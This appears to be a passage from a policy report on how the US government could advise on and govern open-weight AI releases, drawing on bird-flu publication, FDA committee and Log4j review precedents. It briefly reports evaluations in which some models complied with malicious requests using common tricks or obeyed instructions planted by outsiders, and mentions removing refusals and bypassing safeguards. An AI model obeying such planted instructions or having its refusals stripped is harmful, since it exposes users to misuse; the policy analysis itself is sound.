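Flaws will also turn up after release. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, recommends that developers include AI models in their policies for receiving vulnerability reports and fixing the vulnerabilities. For this, Tarnside needs a contact address, someone to read the messages, and a public notice with each corrected version. Because the company can't recall old copies, it should ask the hosting site to put the notice on the download page. Anyone who finds a dangerous ability rather than a bug should report it privately to the laboratory first.

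Most modified versions of a model should be exempt from retesting. A modified version could keep the original's test result unless its developer has added hazardous training data, given the model new tools, or used more than a set amount of computing to train it further. A copy that has only had its refusals removed needs no new test, because the laboratory already tested the original with its refusals removed.

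### Testing a model to learn whether to test it

SB 1047's guidelines were circular, so Tarnside would have had to show that its model was harmless before it qualified for advice on how to check. The simplest fix is to offer the guidelines to every developer whose model has no test result yet, and to move the model to a stricter procedure if it fails. The council still needs a rule for which developers must submit a model, preferably one that they can apply without testing anything.

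A training compute threshold is such a rule, since the developer knows a model's compute before training begins. Like SB 1047's threshold, it would cover harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones. It would also miss models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a stronger one, because the small model can have abilities that its own training compute doesn't indicate. Adding the original model's compute to a derivative's would avoid the error of judging the derivative by its own compute alone, but the threshold would then also cover Tarnside and most of Qwen's 151,448 derivatives.

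Proposals in Congress have used other criteria to decide which developers have duties. *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that a June 2026 discussion draft put its main duties on developers that built the most powerful models and had more than $500 million in annual revenue. Revenue is easy to check and shows who can afford to comply, but a start-up with no sales can still publish a dangerous model. *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (BillSponsor, 2026) describes a bill that would exempt open-source models from disclosure and help small businesses comply. The exemption would cover volunteers, but also any large company that publishes its models' weights. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would instead base duties on what a system can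 do. This is the most sensible basis, but it brings the circularity back, because somebody must first find out what the system can do.

Comparing a new model with those already public reduces the testing a developer has to do. The tests only have to show whether the new model does better than existing ones at a few hazardous tasks. A general benchmark isn't enough, because it can hide one strong skill, as with GLM-5.3. The council should also compare new models against a list of models fixed at a set date, so that small increases in risk don't add up from one release to the next.

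The two rules work better together. A council can use compute and the questions about training data to decide who submits a model, and the comparison to decide who passes. Anyone who trains on pathogen data would submit their model, whatever its size. This system will still miss developers who lie on the form or honestly misjudge what is in a huge dataset.

### What the government could pay for

Microsoft's open letter compares open-weight models with open-source software, which it credits with creating "a shared foundation of knowledge" for American engineers. The comparison contains a sound economic argument for a subsidy, although many of the signatories would profit from one. A developer who gives a model away can't charge the people who benefit from it, so tends to spend too little on testing that mostly protects others.

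A tax credit lets a company subtract part of its costs from its tax bill. Suppose the state offers Tarnside a credit of 20% of what it spends on training and 50% of what it spends on testing and documentation. The state gives the training credit only if the model passes and Tarnside publishes the weights.

| Tarnside's costs (all figures invented) | Spending | Credit if the model passes and is public | Credit if the model fails and stays private |
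|---|---|---|---|
| Training | $800,000 | $160,000 | $0 |
| Testing and documentation | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | $1,000,000 | $260,000 | $100,000 |

Tarnside gets some money for testing even if its model fails, but $160,000 depends on a pass, which is another reason for the laboratory to run the test. If Tarnside owes only $60,000 in tax this year, an ordinary credit is worth only that much to it this year. The state would have to pay the remaining $200,000 in cash or let the company carry it forward to later years. A university owes no tax on its research, so it gets nothing from an ordinary credit. The credit may also reward releases that would have happened anyway. If ten companies like Tarnside claim the full amount, the state spends $2.6 million. If seven of them would have published regardless, the state has paid about $867,000 for each of the three additional models.

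Public computing time suits the universities and non-profits that a tax credit misses. The *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (LegiScan, 2025) would establish a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource. A House committee approved the bill 29 to 0 in June 2026. According to House Science Committee Republicans, their committee also voted 29 to 0 for voluntary guidelines to help agencies prepare federal data for training AI models. Applicants have to describe a model before they train it, so the people who allocate computing time can ask about hazardous data while it's still easy to leave out. They could also reserve a tenth of each award for testing. However, a committee picks the projects, and it may favour well-known institutions over a company like Tarnside.

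Grants for security work would mainly help the volunteers who maintain widely used software. Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the discussion draft with the $500 million screen, would let the federal cybersecurity agency give these maintainers grants for patching, maintenance and security audits, according to FedScoop. It would also require AI companies to give them access to advanced models that find and fix flaws. Cybersecurity Dive notes that maintainers have been struggling with a flood of AI-generated bug reports. The Cato Institute thinks the compulsory access raises questions.

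The draft's grants are for software maintainers, not model developers, but they also affect open models. Z.ai's list of flaws helped only projects that had someone available to fix them. A council could recommend that grant holders fix serious flaws within a set time, which would let it advise shorter delays for later releases. The draft's sponsors later split it into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September.

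Liability protection costs the government nothing directly, and small developers might value it most, since one lawsuit could bankrupt a company like Tarnside. A law could require courts to presume that a developer took reasonable care if it followed the council's guidelines, published its documentation and answered reports of flaws. The protection should lapse for a developer who knew of a danger and hid it. People harmed by a protected developer's model would find it harder to win compensation. The presumption would also keep protecting developers who followed out-of-date guidelines, so it should cover only models released within, say, two years of the council's last revision.

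### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

Congress has considered one bill devoted to promoting open models, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act (H.R. 10152). PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026) dates the House bill to 27 August 2026. Five days later it was on the agenda in House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Markup of 12 Bills, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade* (2026), and the subcommittee approved it that day.

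The bill's sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), a Colorado Republican, says it directs the Department of Commerce to support the use of American open models by identifying barriers, working with companies and start-ups, and developing policies. The department would also assess the risks of models from foreign adversaries, including censorship, threats to Americans' data and help with weapons. It would publish the results and compare those models with "qualified" American ones on adoption, cost, capabilities and performance.

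Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in a Chinese state newspaper, accuses the bill of double standards because it promotes American models and publicises the risks of foreign ones. The Chinese government has its own models to promote, but the bill does treat American and foreign models differently. In Evans's summary, "qualified" refers to who developed the model, not whether it is safe. The risk assessments cover only foreign models, and the comparison with American models doesn't include risk. A council advising Commerce could recommend the same tests for both. CAISI has already done some of this testing, and in its 2025 study OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model tested.

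Evans's summary doesn't mention an outside council, tax credits or grants, so the bill seems to offer small developers attention more than money. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027, and that Democrats will then control both chambers. If the bill doesn't pass before then, someone will have to introduce it again.

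### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes a bargain with the largest American developers. These companies want Congress to let them cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models, without risking prosecution under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. In return, a company that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. This would indirectly help a company like Tarnside, which would have better American models to adapt and some idea of when to expect the next one.

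The institute argues that developers now choose Chinese models partly because American releases are irregular. Chinese open-weight models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. The institute also cites CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used common tricks, compared with 8% for American reference models. This finding offers less support than it seems to, because a hostile user can also remove the refusals from an American open-weight model. The finding on hijacking is more relevant to honest users. Programs built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted by an outsider.

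The plan concedes that its releases must beat the Chinese alternatives, be safe enough to publish and not threaten the companies' intellectual property, and that the range of models meeting all three conditions may be narrow. AISI measured how far the best Chinese open-weight models lag behind closed models in cyberattack skills. Its figures suggest that an American release would have to match a closed model less than about six months old to beat them at those skills, and such a release would be among the likeliest to fail a risk evaluation. A release that matched an older closed model might still win users if it were cheap and reliable, since the institute believes that Chinese models succeed largely on price.

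Antitrust lawyers may object that companies allowed to discuss security might also discuss prices or release dates, so a law would need to list the permitted subjects. According to the Cato Institute, the Great American AI Act would extend until 2035 an existing law that shields companies from antitrust enforcement when they share information on cyber threats. If that shield also covered information on distillation, companies would have less reason to promise open releases in return for a new one.

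The schedule also creates a problem when a model fails its evaluation. If the company then loses its antitrust protection, the evaluators will be under heavy pressure to pass the model. If the company keeps the protection, it can meet its obligation by submitting models that it expects to fail. A council could suggest that the company keep the protection for a fixed period, say six months, within which it must publish a less capable model that passes.

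## What became of expert advice on dangerous research, medicines and software security

Councils on open-weight models are too new to have much of a record, but governments have taken expert advice on comparable questions for much longer. In the United States, a biosecurity board advised on whether two journals should publish research on bird flu. Committees of doctors and scientists vote on whether new medicines should go on sale. A board of officials and private-sector security experts investigated a serious flaw in open-source software.

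### The bird flu papers

In October 2011, Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted a paper on H5N1, a strain of bird flu, to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin submitted one to *Nature*. Both papers described modified viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might behave in people. The journals could not take the papers back after publishing them, which makes this the closest precedent for deciding whether to release a model's weights.

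The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of experts that advises the US government, reviewed the papers that autumn. Its members thought the research was important because until then nobody had known whether H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals. But they feared that the details would help someone make such a virus. In December they recommended that the journals publish the papers without key details. The advice was not binding, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both studies, agreed with it, and the journals held the papers back, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*.

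The board changed its mind in March 2012. At a World Health Organization meeting in February, researchers had presented unpublished data, and the two groups had then clarified and revised their papers. The board met in private on 29 and 30 March and received a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that all the voting members supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and that they voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's once he had made some scientific clarifications.

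The members disagreed about Fouchier's paper partly because they disagreed about what it showed. The majority thought the viruses it described did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air, so the paper would not help anyone do harm soon. The minority thought the viruses did appear to be both, and that someone could misuse the paper right away.

They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected the findings to help health officials watch for dangerous strains and choose which vaccines to stock, and worried that other countries would cooperate less if the United States withheld them. The minority replied that viruses in nature might evolve differently, and that existing surveillance could not detect a highly contagious strain before it spread.

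Members on both sides wanted a secure way to share sensitive details with the health officials who needed them, but none existed. This made the December compromise hard to carry out, because the journals could not withhold the details from criminals without also withholding them from many health officials.

In an April letter to the NIH, Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers for the March meeting to produce the result they got. The NIH disputed this. Osterholm also directs the research centre that publishes CIDRAP's news. The board's own account of whom it heard gives his complaint some support, because it lists the papers' authors and journal editors, who had an interest in publication. But the board also heard security experts, and a third of the voting members still opposed Fouchier's paper. Outsiders could not judge the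 balance because the board had met in private.

The board may also have reversed its advice for a simpler reason. Kawaoka said in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that he thought the board had come to better understand the work's importance for public health. If so, the board made its first recommendation before its members had the evidence they needed. Even then, its cautious advice was easier to correct than advice to publish would have been, because the journals could still publish later.

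The board's advice went to the NIH director and the health secretary, and then to the rest of the government for consultation, as NSABB (2012) explained on the day of the vote. NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities* lists the secretary's agreement under 20 April, three weeks after the vote. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

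Officials had accepted two opposite recommendations from the board in about four months. This suggests that they took the board seriously, although if Osterholm was right, they also influenced its advice.

A council on open-weight models would have a harder job than the board did. The board's members could read the papers and argue about what they showed, but nobody can find out what a model can do by reading its weights. Developers also usually can't remove one dangerous skill permanently from a finished model, the way an editor can cut a paragraph from a paper. The journals were separate from the researchers and willing to wait, whereas Larkfield would be releasing its own model.

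The council's job would be easier than the board's in one respect, because staged access through Larkfield's own service would come close to the controlled access that the board wanted but couldn't find.

The board also argued that researchers and funders should identify dangerous work well before a paper is ready to publish. The same reasoning supports asking developers about hazardous data before they start training.

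### Votes on new medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell. It can first consult a committee of outside experts, who usually vote, but it does not have to follow their advice. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined all 409 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2010 to 2021. By November 2022, the FDA had followed 262 (88%) of the 298 votes they could compare with its actions. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, which covers 88 meetings, gives a similar figure of 85%.

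These figures may overstate the committees' influence. Most votes are favourable, so an agency that ignored its advisers and approved every new drug would still have agreed with 71% of the votes on them. A better sign of influence is that the FDA eventually approved 97% of the new drugs a committee had supported and 33% of those it had opposed.

Even that difference doesn't prove that the votes changed the FDA's decisions. Daval and colleagues suggest that the FDA may often find its advisers convincing, but that the advisers may also predict what the agency was going to do anyway. The FDA might even organise a committee to get the answer it wants, which is what Osterholm accused the NIH of doing.

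When the FDA departed from a vote, it was usually the more permissive side:

| Subject of the vote | Votes compared | FDA followed the vote | FDA was more permissive | FDA was stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a new drug | 207 | 182 | 20 | 5 |
| Approving a new use for an existing drug | 57 | 51 | 3 | 3 |
| Taking a safety measure, such as a new warning | 26 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Withdrawing an approval granted early | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
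| Total | 298 | 262 | 26 | 10 |

How often the FDA appears to follow its advisers depends largely on how long one waits before counting. When the FDA approved a new drug, it typically did so 74 days after a favourable vote or 700 days after an unfavourable one. One year after the votes, it had followed favourable and unfavourable ones about equally often. An earlier study of votes from 2008 to 2015, cited by Daval and colleagues, stopped counting after a year. It found that the FDA disagreed with its advisers 22% of the time and that, in those cases, the FDA was more often the stricter of the two.

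Many of the late approvals may therefore reflect new trial results rather than FDA decisions to overrule its advisers. But the FDA rarely asked the advisers to review those results. Committees voted a second time on only eight drugs, and for six of them the vote changed from opposing approval to supporting it. A council that advises Larkfield to wait should ask to review any new evidence offered as a reason to stop waiting. Otherwise officials can follow its advice for a few months and then reverse it without consulting the council.

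The FDA also consults its committees less than it used to. The number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. Daval and colleagues cite another study that found the share of new drugs sent to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on the agency, suggests that it avoids reconvening advisers before controversial reversals to protect its reputation. That is possible, but meetings also take a lot of time and money, and their number doesn't show the FDA's motive. Officials can agree with a council almost every time they consult it, yet consult it on fewer and fewer decisions. A law could prevent this by listing the decisions on which officials must consult the council.

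Advice counts for more when the regulator can refuse permission. A company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so the drug stays off the market while the agency considers its advisers' unfavourable vote. The company has good reason to run another trial, and the agency can wait for the results. Under a law without such a requirement, Larkfield can publish on 1 June unless somebody stops it, so if the minister does nothing about the council's advice to delay, the weights go online.

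The committees' advice is also public, because the law requires their meetings to be open except in rare cases. An official who overrules them has to expect questions. The FDA drew heavy criticism when it approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after a nearly unanimous committee vote against it. Since the drug was still approved, publicity probably makes advice harder to ignore but doesn't prevent officials from ignoring it.

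Drug review differs most from AI review in the evidence available. Before a committee votes on a drug, the company has usually tested it on people who have the disease it is meant to treat. A laboratory that tests an open-weight model has to guess how strangers will change it and what they will use it for. The FDA can also correct some of its mistakes, as when it asked a company to withdraw two uses of a cancer drug, but an official who has permitted the release of weights has no equivalent remedy.

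### The Log4j review

Log4j is free, open-source software that records what a computer system is doing. Programmers have built it into thousands of other packages. In November 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported a flaw in it to the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that supports the project. The flaw could give an attacker broad control of a system, and somebody made it public before Apache had released a fix. Nobody had a list of where Log4j was in use, so organisations had to search their own systems for it while attackers were trying to break in. One US government department spent 33,000 hours on the problem.

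The Department of Homeland Security had just set up a Cyber Safety Review Board, whose 15 members came from government and industry. The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, gave it Log4j as its first case. The board could not compel anyone to give evidence. It sent written questions and held interviews, and nearly 80 organisations and individuals took part, according to the board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The board's leaders believed companies had come to understand that it was not a regulator and wasn't trying to assign blame.

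The board relied on voluntary evidence, which left gaps. It asked the Chinese government about press reports that it had punished Alibaba over how the company reported the Log4j flaw. The government sent a statement about Log4j but did not answer that question. The board learned of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, and found less exploitation than many experts had predicted. But many organisations didn't record such attacks, and few had a duty to report them, so nobody could be sure of these findings.

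In October 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board (2022) published a review of its own work. Some organisations had refused to provide all or part of the information it requested about the Log4j software flaw, even though the board considered this an "easy" case. The flaw had affected thousands of organisations and few were under investigation, so most had little to hide. The board expected more difficulty when an incident concerned a single company, and it asked Congress for a limited power to subpoena evidence. The Log4j review had also taken nearly 136 days instead of the 90 originally allowed, and members had filled staffing gaps on their own time.

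A council that had to judge Larkfield's model would face the difficult case at once, because it would be asking one company for evidence that might delay the company's own product. It would also have only a few weeks, and its members would have other jobs.

The board made 19 recommendations, several of them about the volunteers who maintain open-source software. It asked maintainers to adopt secure coding practices, tell users clearly about security problems, and join community programmes that offer training and audits. It wanted universities to teach secure coding in every computer science degree. It also asked other people to contribute money and labour:

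- Federal agencies should have their own IT staff help maintain the open-source software they depend on.
- Companies should pay developers and security engineers to work on the projects they build into their products.
- The government and industry should run a pilot that lists the most widely used packages, estimates what it would cost to maintain them, and finds the money.

The requests for money and labour matter more than the advice to maintainers, because volunteers with no spare time can't do much with a training course. The board also recommended studying the incentives to write secure software, including possible changes to legal liability. This fits the evidence it heard, since many witnesses stressed that open-source maintainers are usually unpaid.

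Federal agencies later did some of this kind of work. The National Science Foundation invited proposals on securing open-source software, and agencies received over a hundred substantive responses when they asked the open-source community what to prioritise, according to the Office of the National Cyber Director's *Securing the Open Source Software Ecosystem* (2024). In August 2024 the White House (2024) listed the government's first open-source program office among 12 areas of activity.

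It is hard to know how much credit the board deserves for this. The White House held a meeting on software security in January 2022, a month before the board first met, so officials might have done much of the same work without the board's advice.

The board's recommendations about itself had less success. FedScoop reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had asked CISA what it had done to improve the board's operations. CISA claimed progress but gave no evidence that it was carrying out the recommendations. Congress never gave the board the subpoena power it had asked for.

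The Department of Homeland Security dismissed all members of its Cyber Safety Review Board on 20 January 2025, along with those of its AI Safety and Security Board. In a memo, the acting secretary gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the review board had recently begun investigating how a China-backed group hacked nine American telecommunications companies. A letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) called the dismissals "brash and shortsighted" and urged the new secretary to reinstate the members or quickly appoint qualified replacements.

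Members of Congress have since proposed boards with a firmer legal basis. In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill for a board to investigate cyberattacks by AI agents. Johnson (2026) reports in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* that the board could subpoena witnesses and would have its own engineers and forensic experts. The president would appoint its five members for five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three could belong to the same party.

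In November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres proposed a similar board within CISA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. Neither board would assign legal liability, which might encourage companies to be frank.

These boards, like the Log4j board, would mostly explain what had already gone wrong. That approach suits software flaws, because a maintainer can publish a fix and honest users want to install it. But some honest users want the dangerous abilities of an open-weight model. Network defenders, for example, want a model that can find software flaws, so many users would refuse a version without that ability.

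### Five tests for a council

These cases suggest five questions for judging a council. Did its advice arrive before the decision? Could the public read it? Did officials answer it? Did it change the outcome? Was the advice right in hindsight?

| | H5N1 papers | Drug committees | Log4j review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the advice arrive before the decision? | Yes, before publication, but after the researchers had finished their work | Yes, when the FDA asked for it, though it rarely asked again before a late approval | Too late for the Log4j emergency, but in time for later policy |
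| Could the public read it? | The findings and vote totals, but not the discussion | Yes, and nearly all the meetings were open | Yes |
| Did officials answer it? | Yes, within three weeks | Yes, by approving or refusing the drug, sometimes years later | In part; CISA couldn't show that it was acting on the advice about the board itself |
| Did it change the outcome? | Yes; the journals waited, and the board asked for changes to Fouchier's paper | Probably, but nobody knows how often | Unclear; related work had already begun |
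| Was it right in hindsight? | Unknown; there has been no publicly known misuse | Unknown; the study compared votes with decisions, not with how patients fared | Too early to say; the board expected vulnerable copies to remain for a decade or longer |

A council can pass the first three tests through good procedure, because the law can set deadlines, require publication and oblige officials to reply. The Log4j board did well on publication, but that didn't protect it when a new administration took over.

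Officials rarely record what they would have done without advice, so it is harder to establish whether the advice changed a decision. Suppose officials follow a council's advice in 88 cases out of 100. The advice probably changed about eight decisions if they already leaned the same way in 80 of the 100 cases, but it may have changed none if they already leaned that way in 88. A minister could settle this with little effort by writing down a provisional decision before reading the council's advice. The note could stay confidential until after the release to avoid putting pressure on the council.

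Advice about the worst dangers is the hardest to judge in hindsight. No misuse of the H5N1 papers is publicly known, but that would be the likely outcome whether the chance of misuse was one in a million or one in fifty. If the journals had withheld the papers, nobody would have learned whether publishing them would have led to an attack. The six members who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper may have been right about the risk, even though no misuse is known.

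A council can make its judgement easier to check by including forecasts that will come true or fail within months. If it advises Larkfield to delay for two months, it might predict that makers of hospital software will fix 80% of the known flaws by 1 August. If they fix only 20%, the council was wrong about how useful the delay would be and should say so before recommending another.

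## How the United States has decided on open models since 2024

No standing council has advised the US government on open models since the Commerce Department's NTIA finished its public inquiry in July 2024. Since then, officials have made most decisions after hearing from companies in private. They have not published the decision that most directly concerns open weights, an exemption from safety review.

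### From the revoked order to the Action Plan

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden order that had commissioned NTIA's inquiry. He held no public consultation first, although the Republican platform had promised the repeal the previous summer. The repeal did not change how freely developers could release open models, because NTIA had advised against restricting them yet. But the order had also required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and those reports would have provided some of the evidence NTIA wanted officials to collect.

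The administration asked the public for comments on a national AI plan in February 2025 and received more than 10,000. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published that July, the White House wrote that open models could have "geostrategic value" and left developers to decide whether to release them. It also promised practical help, such as easier access to computing power for start-ups and universities. Many technology companies had asked for such support. The White House did not explain in the plan how officials weighed the comments, so it is hard to know which ones influenced it.

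OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, for more safety testing. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that the company deliberately fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and released it. A council would want a government laboratory to run much the same tests. But OpenAI chose the tests and the comparison itself, and nobody outside the company had to agree with the result. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

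### An order and a letter in June 2026

The administration became more cautious about closed models in 2026. In April Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws and strictly limited the release. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that outlined a voluntary programme for companies to submit their most advanced models for government review.

Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person, even one living in the United States, could use two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all its customers, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Fable came back on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions.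 The government never published anything about the episode in the Federal Register, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

The advice behind the letter seems to have been equally private. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the host describes a phone call in which Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told someone in the administration about ways around the model's safeguards. Jassy may well have been right to call, but Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and develops its own models, so an official would have wanted a second opinion from somebody with no stake in either company. A standing council could have given one within days.

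The letter could only have worked on a closed model. Anthropic received it at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took the models offline that day. If the company had published the weights on the Tuesday before, people abroad would already have had copies.

### The August exemption

Officials then had to decide which models the voluntary review would cover. At a closed White House meeting on 4 August, they reportedly told technology companies that it would not cover open-weight models.

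The evidence for this exemption is good but secondhand. A Bloomberg report, published in The Straits Times as *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. POLITICO's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) relies on three anonymous sources, some of whom may also have spoken to Bloomberg. Bloomberg's report focuses on Chinese models, while POLITICO's covers open models generally. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that the exemption includes models made by American companies.

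Hess added that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the exemption ends if an open-weight model becomes as capable as the best closed ones, or how the framework treats a company that submits a closed model for review and later publishes the weights.

There are reasonable arguments for the exemption. POLITICO reported that open models did not yet match the most advanced American ones, and a new programme with few testers might sensibly start with the strongest models. A Chinese company also has little reason to volunteer its model to the US government. But by then open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed ones in AISI's cyberattack tests, so the first argument may not hold for long.

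The exemption probably has a bigger downside for American open-weight models than for Chinese ones. Government testers can download any model once its weights are public, and they tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 even before its weights were public. But no programme now invites a company like Larkfield to submit its model earlier. Larkfield might have done so in April, when a bad result could still have led it to delay the release.

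Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the companies expected at the meeting. All three sell access to closed models. There is no public record of whether officials also asked researchers, hospitals or small open-weight developers.

### Who wanted what

Federal officials disagreed about open models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and that the administration wanted to support American models. Other officials considered restricting open-weight models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen American intellectual property through distillation.

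Cairncross also opposed regulation in general, arguing that any rules would be obsolete within 48 hours of adoption. This objection applies more to fixed technical rules than to outside advice, since a council can meet again when a new model appears.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that open-weight models help AI's long-term development and its security, a view that also serves Nvidia's interests as a chip seller. Huang has unusual access to President Trump. Lau and colleagues report that the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers after he lobbied for months. When Huang resigned during a scandal in November 2026, Trump pressed Nvidia's board to take him back. A council that gives written advice would have to compete with this kind of personal access.

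The exemption was a defeat for Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants mandatory tests for both open and closed models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, he calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also argues that barring American companies from using Chinese models would protect firms like his from competition but wouldn't stop criminals, because they are unlikely to be running legitimate businesses.

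Anthropic has a commercial interest in strict tests for its cheaper rivals. But the tests Amodei proposes would also apply to its own models, and the government had just shown with Fable that it was willing to act against Anthropic's models.

OpenAI's position is less clear. It signed the July open letter in favour of open weights, but The Decoder notes reports that it was still lobbying against them. OpenAI has both open and closed models, so it has a financial reason to support or oppose open weights.

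Companies that build on other people's models mostly want access to continue. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* describes a July letter from the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies. The letter cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. Dille's (2026) *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* reports that the Business Software Alliance made this appeal in December, citing lower costs. These companies have a commercial interest too, but it is closer to the public's because their customers may also pay less.

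### Kimi K3 and the limits of domestic advice

Even if the review had covered open-weight models, it would not have bound a developer in China. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the full weights by 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and within a day had passed Fable 5 to top a widely watched coding leaderboard, a first for a Chinese model, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). An American council could have advised a two-month delay, but Moonshot could have ignored the advice, and no American regulator could have ordered the company to wait.

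The government can regulate how Americans use Chinese open models. In November officials were considering whether to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The requirement would cover Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the chairmen of two House committees went further and urged a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure. Their report also found that the United States lacked open-weight models that could compete with the Chinese ones on price and performance.

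Such measures might reduce dependence on Chinese companies and protect government data. They would do almost nothing about a criminal who downloads Kimi K3 to attack a hospital, because he would ignore a disclosure requirement. A council asked about foreign models should consider these risks separately from criminal misuse, since a ban that reduces them could be mistaken for progress against misuse.

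China's government has more power over Moonshot. The day after Kimi K3's release, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "encourage open-source", though he also warned about AI's advance. China has since proposed new export controls. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke interprets them as a sign that Beijing can shut off the supply of open models, not that it is doing so now. American start-ups may therefore depend on advice that Chinese officials receive.

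An American council might therefore find contacts in China useful. Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that he planned a bill to let AI companies, universities and think tanks work with Chinese counterparts on shared safety measures and testing methods, Saxena reports. Agreement on testing methods could give both governments results they could compare, though it would not oblige Moonshot to delay anything.

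### What export controls can reach

An export control requires a company to get a licence before it sends a controlled item abroad or, in some cases, gives a foreigner access to it. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints, which for a model like Kimi K3 all come before publication.

Chips are the most obvious one, because training a leading model takes thousands of them and few companies make the best. The White House science director, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 75,000 American chips to Alibaba, nearly four times as many, but none of the chips approved for Chinese buyers had shipped. Nvidia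 says it has since halted its H200 shipments to China. An adviser worried about the next Kimi would probably do more good by commenting on those export licences than on the model's release.

Chinese developers can also rent chips in data centres outside China. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November to address this loophole. Critics of chip controls argue that cutting off American sales mainly speeds up China's own chip industry, which would weaken the controls over time.

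Distillation is harder to control. Kratsios said Moonshot had improperly extracted data from American models this way. The House committees' report describes Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where a request comes from. A licence requirement does little to stop developers who lie about their identity, so much depends on how well American companies check their customers.

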